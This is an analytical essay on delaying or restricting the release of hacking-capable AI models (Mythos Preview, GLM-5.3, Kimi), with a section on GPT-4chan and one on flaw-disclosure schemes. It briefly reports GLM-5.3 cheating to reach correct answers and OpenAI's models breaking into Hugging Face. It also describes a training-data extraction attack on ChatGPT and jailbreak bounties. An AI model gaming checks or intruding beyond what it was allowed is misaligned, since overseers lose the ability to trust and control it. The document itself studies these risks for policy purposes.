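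OpenAI used the time to study GPT-2 with outside researchers. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted it could not know about every threat. No obvious wave of misuse followed the full release either, so the delay probably prevented little harm. Researchers learned something about the risk during the delay, but they did not develop a fix comparable to a software patch.

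### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a better test, because defenders could use the delay to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced the model in early April 2026 but gave access only to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the company was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to turn a vulnerability into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. Outside evidence supported the claim that this was new. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and placed the model around seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI found that the model could break into systems with weak security.

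The first partners build and maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, most had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and the total had passed 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

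On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Only a week before the release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. The safeguards may have been nearly finished by then, but outsiders could not tell what had changed in that week.

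The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and its companion, Mythos 5. Anthropic released successors to both models in November.

### How many vulnerabilities did anyone fix?

It is unclear how many of the partners' 10,000 vulnerabilities have been fixed. Mozilla fixed the 271 it found in Firefox, but Anthropic's count of patches covers its own search of open-source software, not the partners' findings. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%.

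Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives later figures. They cover vulnerabilities of every severity that any Claude model found between November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

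Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic had reported. This is far below Project Zero's 95%, but the comparison is unfair to Anthropic in some ways. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, so some are probably mistaken. Others were only days old. Maintainers had patched at most 34% of the reviewed reports, assuming all 629 patches were for reviewed reports.

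In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: much of the 90-day period remained, some maintainers fixed vulnerabilities without announcing it, and the reports added to the work of people who were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The first reason should have mattered less by November, but the patched share was no higher. The May figure, however, covered only serious vulnerabilities.

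Paid staff seem to patch their own code much faster than open-source volunteers do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product for business customers, companies used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and private reporting. Open-source projects may therefore have gained less from early access to a better model than they would have from more people to write patches.

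A backlog had also built up before the reporting stage. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had reached maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,000 or so would be duplicates or flaws that maintainers would decline to fix, but Anthropic says many are real vulnerabilities it has not had the capacity to report. No disclosure deadline is running for these, because their maintainers do not know about them.

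Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, called the whole programme a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He found it suspicious that so few of the vulnerabilities had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

The available evidence mostly goes against him on the last point. Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, a test that uses real vulnerabilities in existing software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

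His complaint about trust was fairer, and Anthropic has since partly addressed it. For each finding, the dashboard lists a hash, a string of characters calculated from the written details. Once Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recalculate the hash, and a match shows that nobody has changed them since the hash was listed. Until then, the hash cannot show whether a finding is serious or even real.

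### GLM-5.3's eleven days

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

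Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the surprise was how much better the model became at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.5% and 78% for the best hosted models.

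During the delay, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai had already been working with two Chinese universities and several security companies. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among them. Z.ai announced the results of that work when it announced the model, so these partners had a longer head start than anyone who first heard about GLM-5.3 in August.

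Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. The oldest dated from 1981. At launch, 53 were public and 2,383, or 98%, were still under embargo (news.baeke.info, 2026).

Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, after eleven days. It is unclear how many of the 2,383 vulnerabilities had a fix by then, because a vulnerability can stay under embargo after the vendor has patched it. But serious open-source vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, so a vendor that first received a report on the day of the announcement would typically still have been working on a fix.

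The release also weakened the embargo, because Z.ai had given everyone the model that found these vulnerabilities. That must have made rediscovery more likely, although strangers who ran the model on the same 269 projects would not have found exactly the same flaws, since results vary between runs and experts had helped find the originals. Z.ai could have delayed the release until vendors had fixed the worst vulnerabilities, instead of until a set date.

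Z.ai said the two weeks were for safety testing and stronger safeguards. It added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring could work only on servers that Z.ai or a cooperative host controlled. The training stayed with the weights, but it seems to have had little effect. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the released model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios it was given by the security company Irregular.

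According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, the licence also requires businesses that offer access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if their annual revenue exceeds $10 billion. The clause could influence a few very large cloud companies, but it does not apply to a small criminal group, which would probably ignore a licence anyway. By 2 September people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, about 441,000 times.

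### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

The removal reduced the model's improvement over its predecessor by about a sixth. It also doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who can try many targets would hardly notice. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 also suggests that a developer cannot easily improve a model's work on long, complicated programming tasks without making it better at building exploits.

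Someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material about attacks, much of which is easy to find. This takes more effort than getting round a refusal, so the measure may still discourage casual misuse.

Moonshot's decision to publish both scores may be more useful than the reduction itself. Anyone deciding whether to rely on this kind of protection can see how much it achieved and how much ability remained. The cost to Moonshot also seems to have been small. On 3 December the model led open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

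### How long was the head start?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail hosted ones by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a security expert. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the hosted model that had performed about as well and compared their release dates. The last row shows the later estimate by Barry at Epoch AI.

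| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable hosted model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI: short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI: short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI: simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry: combined benchmarks | The best hosted models of the time | 6–7 months |

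CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a hosted model from February. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks than to the simulated network, because it had fewer networks to test on. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

These lags are for open-weight models that matched hosted models from late 2025 and early 2026. AISI warned that they do not predict how long open-weight models will take to catch up after the much larger jump of April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared.

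Another developer reproduced part of that jump in under four months. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. In July the two governments' testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were about to be released, completed it in one attempt out of ten. On average, however, K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also tried K3 on 41 known vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 did not run code of its own choosing through any of them, whereas the leading models did so through 20 on average.

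GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview, though how close is disputed. CAISI's assessment of 17 September called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic went further, writing that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On that view, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about 20 weeks, from early April to 25 August. This is close to the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated as the best delay for Mythos Preview in one version of their model.

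Barry's estimate implies a longer head start. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best hosted models, it had reached their level of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular's results also suggest a longer head start. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It was following a progression that Irregular had first seen in hosted models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

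Commercial rivalry may explain part of the disagreement, but the tests may also measure different things. A model can build some complete exploits, as Mythos Preview did, and still fail much more often than it succeeds. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code, about 80% of the successful runs it examined relied on code the model had memorized in training. Irregular also saw this reliance in hosted models. Scores on familiar software may therefore overstate how well a model would do on code it has never seen.

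Defenders had a shorter head start over attackers who used hosted models. AISI saw a jump similar to Mythos Preview's in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month, and by July four publicly released hosted models had completed the simulated network attack. Withholding Mythos Preview delayed attackers who could get past the developers' controls on those models by perhaps three months at most.

Repairs did not keep up, even by the longer estimates. The dashboard total only grows, so maintainers had patched at most 629 of Anthropic's open-source findings by the day GLM-5.3's weights came out. The partners' private fixes would raise that number, possibly by a lot.

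A lower price is another reason for attackers to switch when a comparable open-weight model appears. One full run of the simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

### What the lack of reported attacks can show

In October, Nathan Lambert observed that investigators had publicly tied few serious attacks to GLM-5.3, about two months after its release.

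Before an attack appears in such a count, somebody has to notice it, work out that the attacker used AI, identify the model and publish the finding. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators normally can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it. They do sometimes succeed. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. But many break-ins take months to discover, so two months is a short time to wait for evidence.

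Suppose each serious attack has a probability *q* of becoming publicly linked to the model within two months. If *n* attacks took place, and each had the same independent chance, the probability of hearing about none of them is:

(1 − *q*)^*n*

If each attack had a 50% chance of being reported, five attacks would all go unreported only about 3% of the time, so an absence of reports would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If the chance were 5%, even 20 attacks would all go unreported 36% of the time, and it would take about 60 to bring that figure down to 5%. Nobody knows the actual chance, but it is probably low for a quiet theft of data.

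Lambert's observation is therefore weak evidence about spying and ordinary theft, but strong evidence that there was no disaster on the scale of WannaCry, because people would have noticed one even if they could not name the model behind it.

The evidence would be better if incident investigators routinely looked for signs of AI use and published how often they could not tell whether attackers had used AI. A rise in attacks on software that GLM-5.3 is especially good at exploiting would also be informative, even if nobody could prove which model an attacker had used.

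### The cryptographic findings of December

In December, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted discoveries rather than a model. Their AI research had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, and they had told the US government about them. Early that month, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

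The companies replied on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

This case is closer to coordinated disclosure than the others, because the companies are keeping specific weaknesses private. But a cryptographic method can be part of thousands of products, with no single vendor to repair it, and replacing one can take many years. In 2005, cryptographers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method then used to verify websites, but the main browsers didn't stop accepting it until 2017. A 90-day embargo would give people time to start planning a replacement, but rarely enough time to complete the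 switch.

The NSA's role is also awkward because it helps protect American systems but keeps some weaknesses secret for its own use, as it reportedly did with EternalBlue. If the agency helps decide who learns of a weakness and when, people outside the United States will have reason to wonder which of its two jobs influenced the decision.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* argues against slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If others can make the same discoveries, a pause in America would leave defenders knowing less without stopping anyone else. She objects to the pause the NSA reportedly wanted, but her argument doesn't rule out keeping a particular attack private while people prepare a replacement.

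Her argument depends on how soon somebody else could find the same weaknesses. AISI's estimate of four to seven months can't be used to predict this, because it covers only hacking, and AISI warned against applying it to other abilities. Cryptographic research may be harder to repeat if it needs an unreleased model and a lot of computing power. But mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct a result once they know it exists, and the companies have now disclosed that the weaknesses exist.

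## Would credit, money and public criticism restrain model developers?

The developers that held something back in 2026 mostly decided for themselves how long to wait, and few would have broken any rule by releasing it sooner. Security researchers wait partly because they want credit and money and want to avoid public criticism. Credit and money mostly encourage model developers to release early. Public criticism can affect the large laboratories, but people in AI do not yet agree on which releases deserve it.

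### What a developer loses by waiting

A researcher who keeps a vulnerability private for 90 days usually gets as much credit as one who publishes immediately. Someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime and share the credit, but this was unlikely at the rediscovery rates measured in 2017.

A model developer is much more likely to lose its lead. Suppose rivals match a new model six months after its developer finishes it, which is roughly the lag AISI and Epoch AI estimated for hacking. If the developer restricts access for three of those months, the public can use the model for only half the time it is ahead.

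Lambert described this problem on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release a finished model, while Z.ai probably takes days. Chinese developers can use the extra time to keep improving their scores. Their newest models then compete with American models that are several months old, which makes customers more likely to choose the Chinese ones. Lambert thought the American companies could withstand this so far because demand for their models was high. The delay would hurt them more if developers came to need data from users to improve the next model.

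Z.ai has a particular reason to hurry, because its results on public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, directly affect its share price. But a company can publish scores without releasing the model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's results, the vulnerabilities it had found and the delay on the same day, and the press covered them together. A developer can therefore get some of the credit for a model before releasing it, though programmers cannot start to rely on the model until they can use it.

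Withholding a model can also improve a company's reputation, as Schneier implied when he called Project Glasswing good publicity. The first company to build a model with an alarming ability benefits most from this. A company that reached the same ability fourth would get little attention for withholding its model, and it may need new customers more than the leaders do.

### Who would pay for a delay?

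A vendor that pays a bounty gets information it can use to repair its own product. When a developer withholds a hazardous model, the benefit is spread across everyone who might have been attacked with it. None of them has much reason to pay the developer, and no bounty programme rewards delaying a release.

The payments would also have to be large. Lambert writes that Z.ai has reportedly reached $1 billion in annual revenue, or about $83 million a month. If delaying a new model for a month cost the company only a tenth of that month's revenue, compensation would come to about $8 million, nearly half of what Google paid all its bounty hunters in 2025. Such payments might encourage companies to build hazardous models or threaten to release them. A rival could also release a similar model a few months after the payment, whereas a vendor can permanently remove a vulnerability it has paid for.

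Developers will probably accept a delay in releasing a model's weights more readily if paying customers can still use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that while Z.ai was holding back the model's weights, it was already offering the model through a coding subscription for $18 to $168 a month. After the release, other companies could run the model on their own servers and compete with Z.ai for those customers. The delay may therefore have cost Z.ai very little.

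### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 hundreds of AI researchers publicly condemned Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, for what he had done with GPT-J, an open-weight language model. He had trained it further on posts from a 4chan message board known for racism and other hatred, and called the result GPT-4chan. He then ran ten bots that used it to post on the same board while posing as people. They made about 30,000 posts in two 24-hour periods, around a tenth of everything on the board (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*).

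Kilcher released a video about the project on 3 June. He also put the model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and published code for running it on a server. He did not publish the code for the bots, and he told researchers to contact him if they wanted the records of the bots' conversations. This was partial restraint, a little like publishing a vulnerability without an exploit.

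Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected on the day the video came out. In the Hugging Face discussion that began with KCramer's *Decision to Post*, she suggested treating the model as medical researchers treat sensitive patient data. Anyone who wanted it would register, describe their research and sign an agreement. Kilcher asked her to name a concrete harm that people could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". Companies now make this marginal-risk argument about hacking.

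Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, answered Kilcher in The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine Kurenkov had co-founded. He compared Kilcher to someone who releases a kit for spreading malicious software and says a few days later that nobody has shown any harm from it. The comparison is fair, because a few days is too short for harm to become visible. But Kilcher had a point about what people could already do. GPT-J and the collection of 4chan posts were both public, so a capable programmer could have built something similar, though the finished model saved them the work.

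Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that after "a lot of internal debate" the company had decided to keep GPT-4chan on its site, provided that the model's documentation warned about its faults and the tool for trying it in a browser stayed off. Other users replied that this addressed the smaller danger, since anyone who downloaded the model could generate posts automatically. By 7 June Hugging Face had hurriedly built a feature to restrict downloads and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it disabled access completely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

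Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford released the open letter on 21 June, after Hugging Face had already acted. A month earlier, both had argued for a review board to develop norms for giving researchers access to powerful models (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, 2022). By 5 July the letter had 360 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and employees of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

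The signatories could agree partly because they did not propose any rule about publishing weights, which would have been harder to agree on. They condemned Kilcher for letting the bots deceive people and fill a forum with hateful posts, but accepted that somebody might have a good reason to train a model on such text. They also admitted that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying these models responsibly. The letter is therefore good evidence that AI researchers will condemn a deceptive experiment, but weaker evidence that they would condemn a release.

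The criticism also seems to have done Kilcher little harm with his own audience. The video soon had 143,000 views, making it his fifth most popular, and his viewers seem to have liked it. He earned no advertising money from it. A few days after it came out, he joked on Twitter that AI ethics people were angry because he had "Rick rolled" them, a reference to an old internet prank. Oakden-Rayner, meanwhile, received transphobic abuse, which Kilcher condemned. If critics can expect such treatment while their target gains viewers, many will find it easier to say nothing.

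A private request might have achieved more. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he released the model, but its feature for restricting downloads was not ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, wrote afterwards that "we probably should have asked him to delay the release". Kilcher might have refused, but Hugging Face could have asked before anyone else had a copy.

### The reaction to GLM-5.3

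GLM-5.3 could do far more damage than GPT-4chan, but opinion about its release was more divided. On 17 August 2026, three days after Z.ai announced the model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that the next open-weight release would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name GLM-5.3 but linked to its launch page.

Most of Brockman's post advises companies on how to defend themselves with AI, including by applying for OpenAI's restricted programme for security work. He did not ask Z.ai to keep the weights private or say that publishing them would be wrong. He treated the release as something that was going to happen and that everyone else had to prepare for, so his post was not the kind of criticism that maintains a norm.

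Brockman, OpenAI's president, was also in a poor position to criticise. In July OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, and he admitted that the company had underestimated what they could do. OpenAI also competes with Z.ai, so supporters of open models could easily dismiss his warning as commercially motivated. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng had made that charge against OpenAI's side of the industry a few weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) wrote that a meaningful fraction of AI safety work was now about "stoking fears to pursue regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

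Z.ai defended its plans on grounds of fairness, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced defensive tools and that a few providers of closed models should not control them, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It promised to audit selected open-source projects and to give some of them access to the model for defensive work. In a post quoted by Axios, the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

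The argument about small defenders is serious, because programmes like Glasswing leave most of them out. But small defenders could have used GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers, unless they had to run the model privately, as Hugging Face did in July.

Other people praised the model. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tested it for finding bugs and that its low cost should make it "a boon for defensive security work" (Knight, 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*). Ng's newsletter, The Batch, ended its report with "Keep the new models coming!" Lambert congratulated Z.ai but was more worried. He thought one company's precautions would matter little, because if Z.ai did not release a model like this, somebody else would. He wanted governments or industry coalitions to lead the preparations.

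An executive at Z.ai could reasonably have concluded that the release had helped the company's reputation. Potential customers and prominent programmers approved, and the best-known warning came from a competitor. The delay also won approval from Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who told Reuters it showed that the management of open-weight risks in China was "becoming more sophisticated". This suggests that a developer can gain some respect by waiting, though a planned delay of only two weeks was enough.

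The wider field was just as divided that summer. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one open letter that stressed the importance of open-weight models and another that called for control over the pace of AI development. Hackers and vendors had argued for years about when to publish vulnerabilities, but both wanted the vendor to fix them. The supporters of these two letters, by contrast, could disagree about whether a given release made anyone safer. Until more of them agree, a developer that releases a hazardous model can expect as much praise as criticism.

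### A few laboratories and many copies

Public criticism is more likely to restrain a large laboratory than an individual like Kilcher. A laboratory has customers, investors and a reputation to protect, and its employees can object or leave. Several signatories of the GPT-4chan letter worked for companies that build large models. If one of those companies had run a similar experiment, it would probably have had to justify it to its own staff.

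Far more people modify models and post new versions. Many are pseudonymous, and they do not need a job at a laboratory or an invitation to a conference. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that removing an open model's safeguards is "trivial". Most reposting is innocent, however, and a norm against it would apply to a lot of useful work. For example, Unsloth's *GLM 5.3 GGUF* is a converted copy of the model for people who want to run it on their own machines.

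Restraint is much less likely to hold when many people have to comply, because one defector is enough to make the weights public. If five laboratories could each release a model with a certain hazardous ability, and each had an independent 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With a hundred people, it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

People who modify models need weights to start from, so they have nothing to modify or repost if the laboratories withhold a model and nobody steals it. A norm of restraint therefore mainly has to influence the laboratories, before they release a model. But as Lambert put it, the spread of an ability depends on "the lowest common denominator", and even a small group of laboratories can include one that cares more about its investors, or about programmers who want free models, than about the critics.

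### Hosting sites

Hosting sites can restrain developers who ignore critics, because those developers may still want a convenient place to put a model. A site can refuse a file, restrict who downloads it or make it harder to find without anyone else's agreement. Hugging Face stopped distributing GPT-4chan within days, even though its developer, Yannic Kilcher, never accepted that he should have withheld it.

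The copy on the Internet Archive shows how little refusing to host a model can achieve once people have downloaded it. Refusal may work better for very large models, which are much harder for a volunteer to store and distribute for free. GPT-J has about six billion weights, which take up roughly 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, which take up about 750 gigabytes even at one byte each. But people can compress models or share them directly with one another, and a Chinese developer refused by Hugging Face could turn to ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba.

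Hugging Face may not want this role for models that can hack. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues for openness, and the company used an earlier GLM model to investigate the attack on its own systems in July. It would be surprising if Hugging Face refused to host the next GLM model. GitHub's experience in 2021 suggests that security researchers would object if a host removed something they used.

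A host would have the most influence before publication, which is also when GPT-4chan's host had the least trouble with the model's supporters. It can ask the uploader to wait, or restrict access before the first download. Either is a much smaller demand on the host than judging every modified copy afterwards. This would do little to stop a developer determined to publish, but Kilcher's case suggests that some people ask for advice first.

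### Reporting flaws in models

People have had much more success extending coordinated disclosure to flaws in AI models. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a broader system in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). Many model flaws, such as treating one group of people unfairly, are not security vulnerabilities. Under their proposal, the developer describes in detail what the model is for and where it falls short, so that outsiders can test the model against that description. An independent panel settles disputes about whether a report describes a real flaw, and the range of reportable flaws can grow over time.

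According to Sean McGregor and colleagues' *To Err Is AI* (2024), 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, at DEF CON in August 2024. A panel from the model's safety programme paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed changing. Changing the documentation is a useful remedy for an open-weight model because the developer can warn users about a flaw even when it cannot repair every copy.

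Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, along with rules of conduct for the people who look for them. They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes with a safe harbour for researchers, who can break a model's terms of use by trying to defeat its safeguards. Their third proposal was a shared system that would pass reports to everyone affected, much as CERT/CC does for software. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past safeguards, often works on several companies' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed.

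Developers have also begun to pay for jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that defeated its safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical hazards. Participants in OpenAI's programme had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement is easier to justify for information about weapons than for a flaw in Zoom, though it has the same drawback.

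A developer can support all of this without becoming more willing to delay a model. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer, like a software vendor, gets cheap help with its own product while the finder does most of the waiting. If the developer holds back a hazardous model, it has to wait itself, and most of the benefit goes to people who may never become its customers.

Better reporting could even lead to earlier releases, because a developer that has tested its safeguards can argue more convincingly that it no longer needs to wait. That argument may be reasonable for a hosted model, since the developer can repair a safeguard when somebody defeats it, but it is much weaker for releasing weights.

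Outsiders also have much less leverage over a release. Someone who thinks a company is about to release a dangerous model can complain, but cannot make a threat comparable to publishing a jailbreak.

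## How would a rule of notice before release work for AI models?

Criticism and money give developers only weak reasons to hold back a hazardous model, so several people have proposed written rules for what a developer should do before releasing one. The proposals are much more detailed about whom the developer should tell than about how long to wait. A fixed window of about 90 days would give maintainers time to fix many of the vulnerabilities that a model capable of hacking can find, but it would mostly postpone the harm from a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

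### Existing proposals

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed a reporting scheme borrowed from computer security. A finder is anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, such as one of the developer's testers or an outside researcher. The finder reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office of the American government, which checks the report and passes it to defenders. Depending on the ability, the defenders might be government agencies, cloud companies or firms that make DNA to order. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that an office of 15 people with about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, most of them from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models.

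In their example, a developer notices partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the cybersecurity agency CISA. Federal agencies then use the model to find vulnerabilities in important systems so that people can patch them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

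A year is generous, since AISI now estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that nobody faced a deadline for reporting a dangerous ability. They suggested adding one, citing a US law that gives companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident. Such a deadline would limit how long a developer can keep quiet, but defenders still wouldn't know when the model will come out.

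They also found reasons a developer might not report at all. Companies feared officials would leak their trade secrets, and were unsure whether antitrust law let them share test results with one another. A tester who got a model to work out classified nuclear information might commit a crime just by receiving it. A notice rule would therefore need its own kind of safe harbour.

Responsible Advanced Access, the Comcast proposal that Aspen Digital published, is about who may use a model early. Garg and colleagues sketch an answer to each of their five questions:

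- **Who is eligible?** Organisations whose failure would damage security, the economy or public safety, and those whose technology makes them likely to find something important.
- **What do they owe in return?** They must keep the model secure, test in an organised way and share what they learn.
- **In what order does access widen?** In phases, so that repairs can start before the next group joins.
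- **Who convenes the parties?** An existing American body, such as the standards agency NIST or a committee that advises the government on telecommunications.
- **Who sets the rules?** They name nobody, but want published terms that define misuse and its consequences in advance.

Garg and colleagues also ask who should pay. An infrastructure operator that learns about more vulnerabilities has to spend more on repairs sooner, and the developer has to supervise the people it gives early access. They think governments may have to contribute, as some have done for software security.

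The paper's history of coordinated disclosure credits CERT/CC with starting the practice in the late 1980s but omits the deadline CERT/CC adopted in 2000. The paper's own proposal has no deadline either.

The American government has set up voluntary early access to AI models. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, a developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough to qualify. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some people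 in the industry had pushed for 14.

The order also created a clearinghouse, which the White House announced on 14 July. Commey says its job is to check and rank vulnerabilities found with AI and send them to defenders in government and critical infrastructure. These tasks are most of what a coordinator would need to do.

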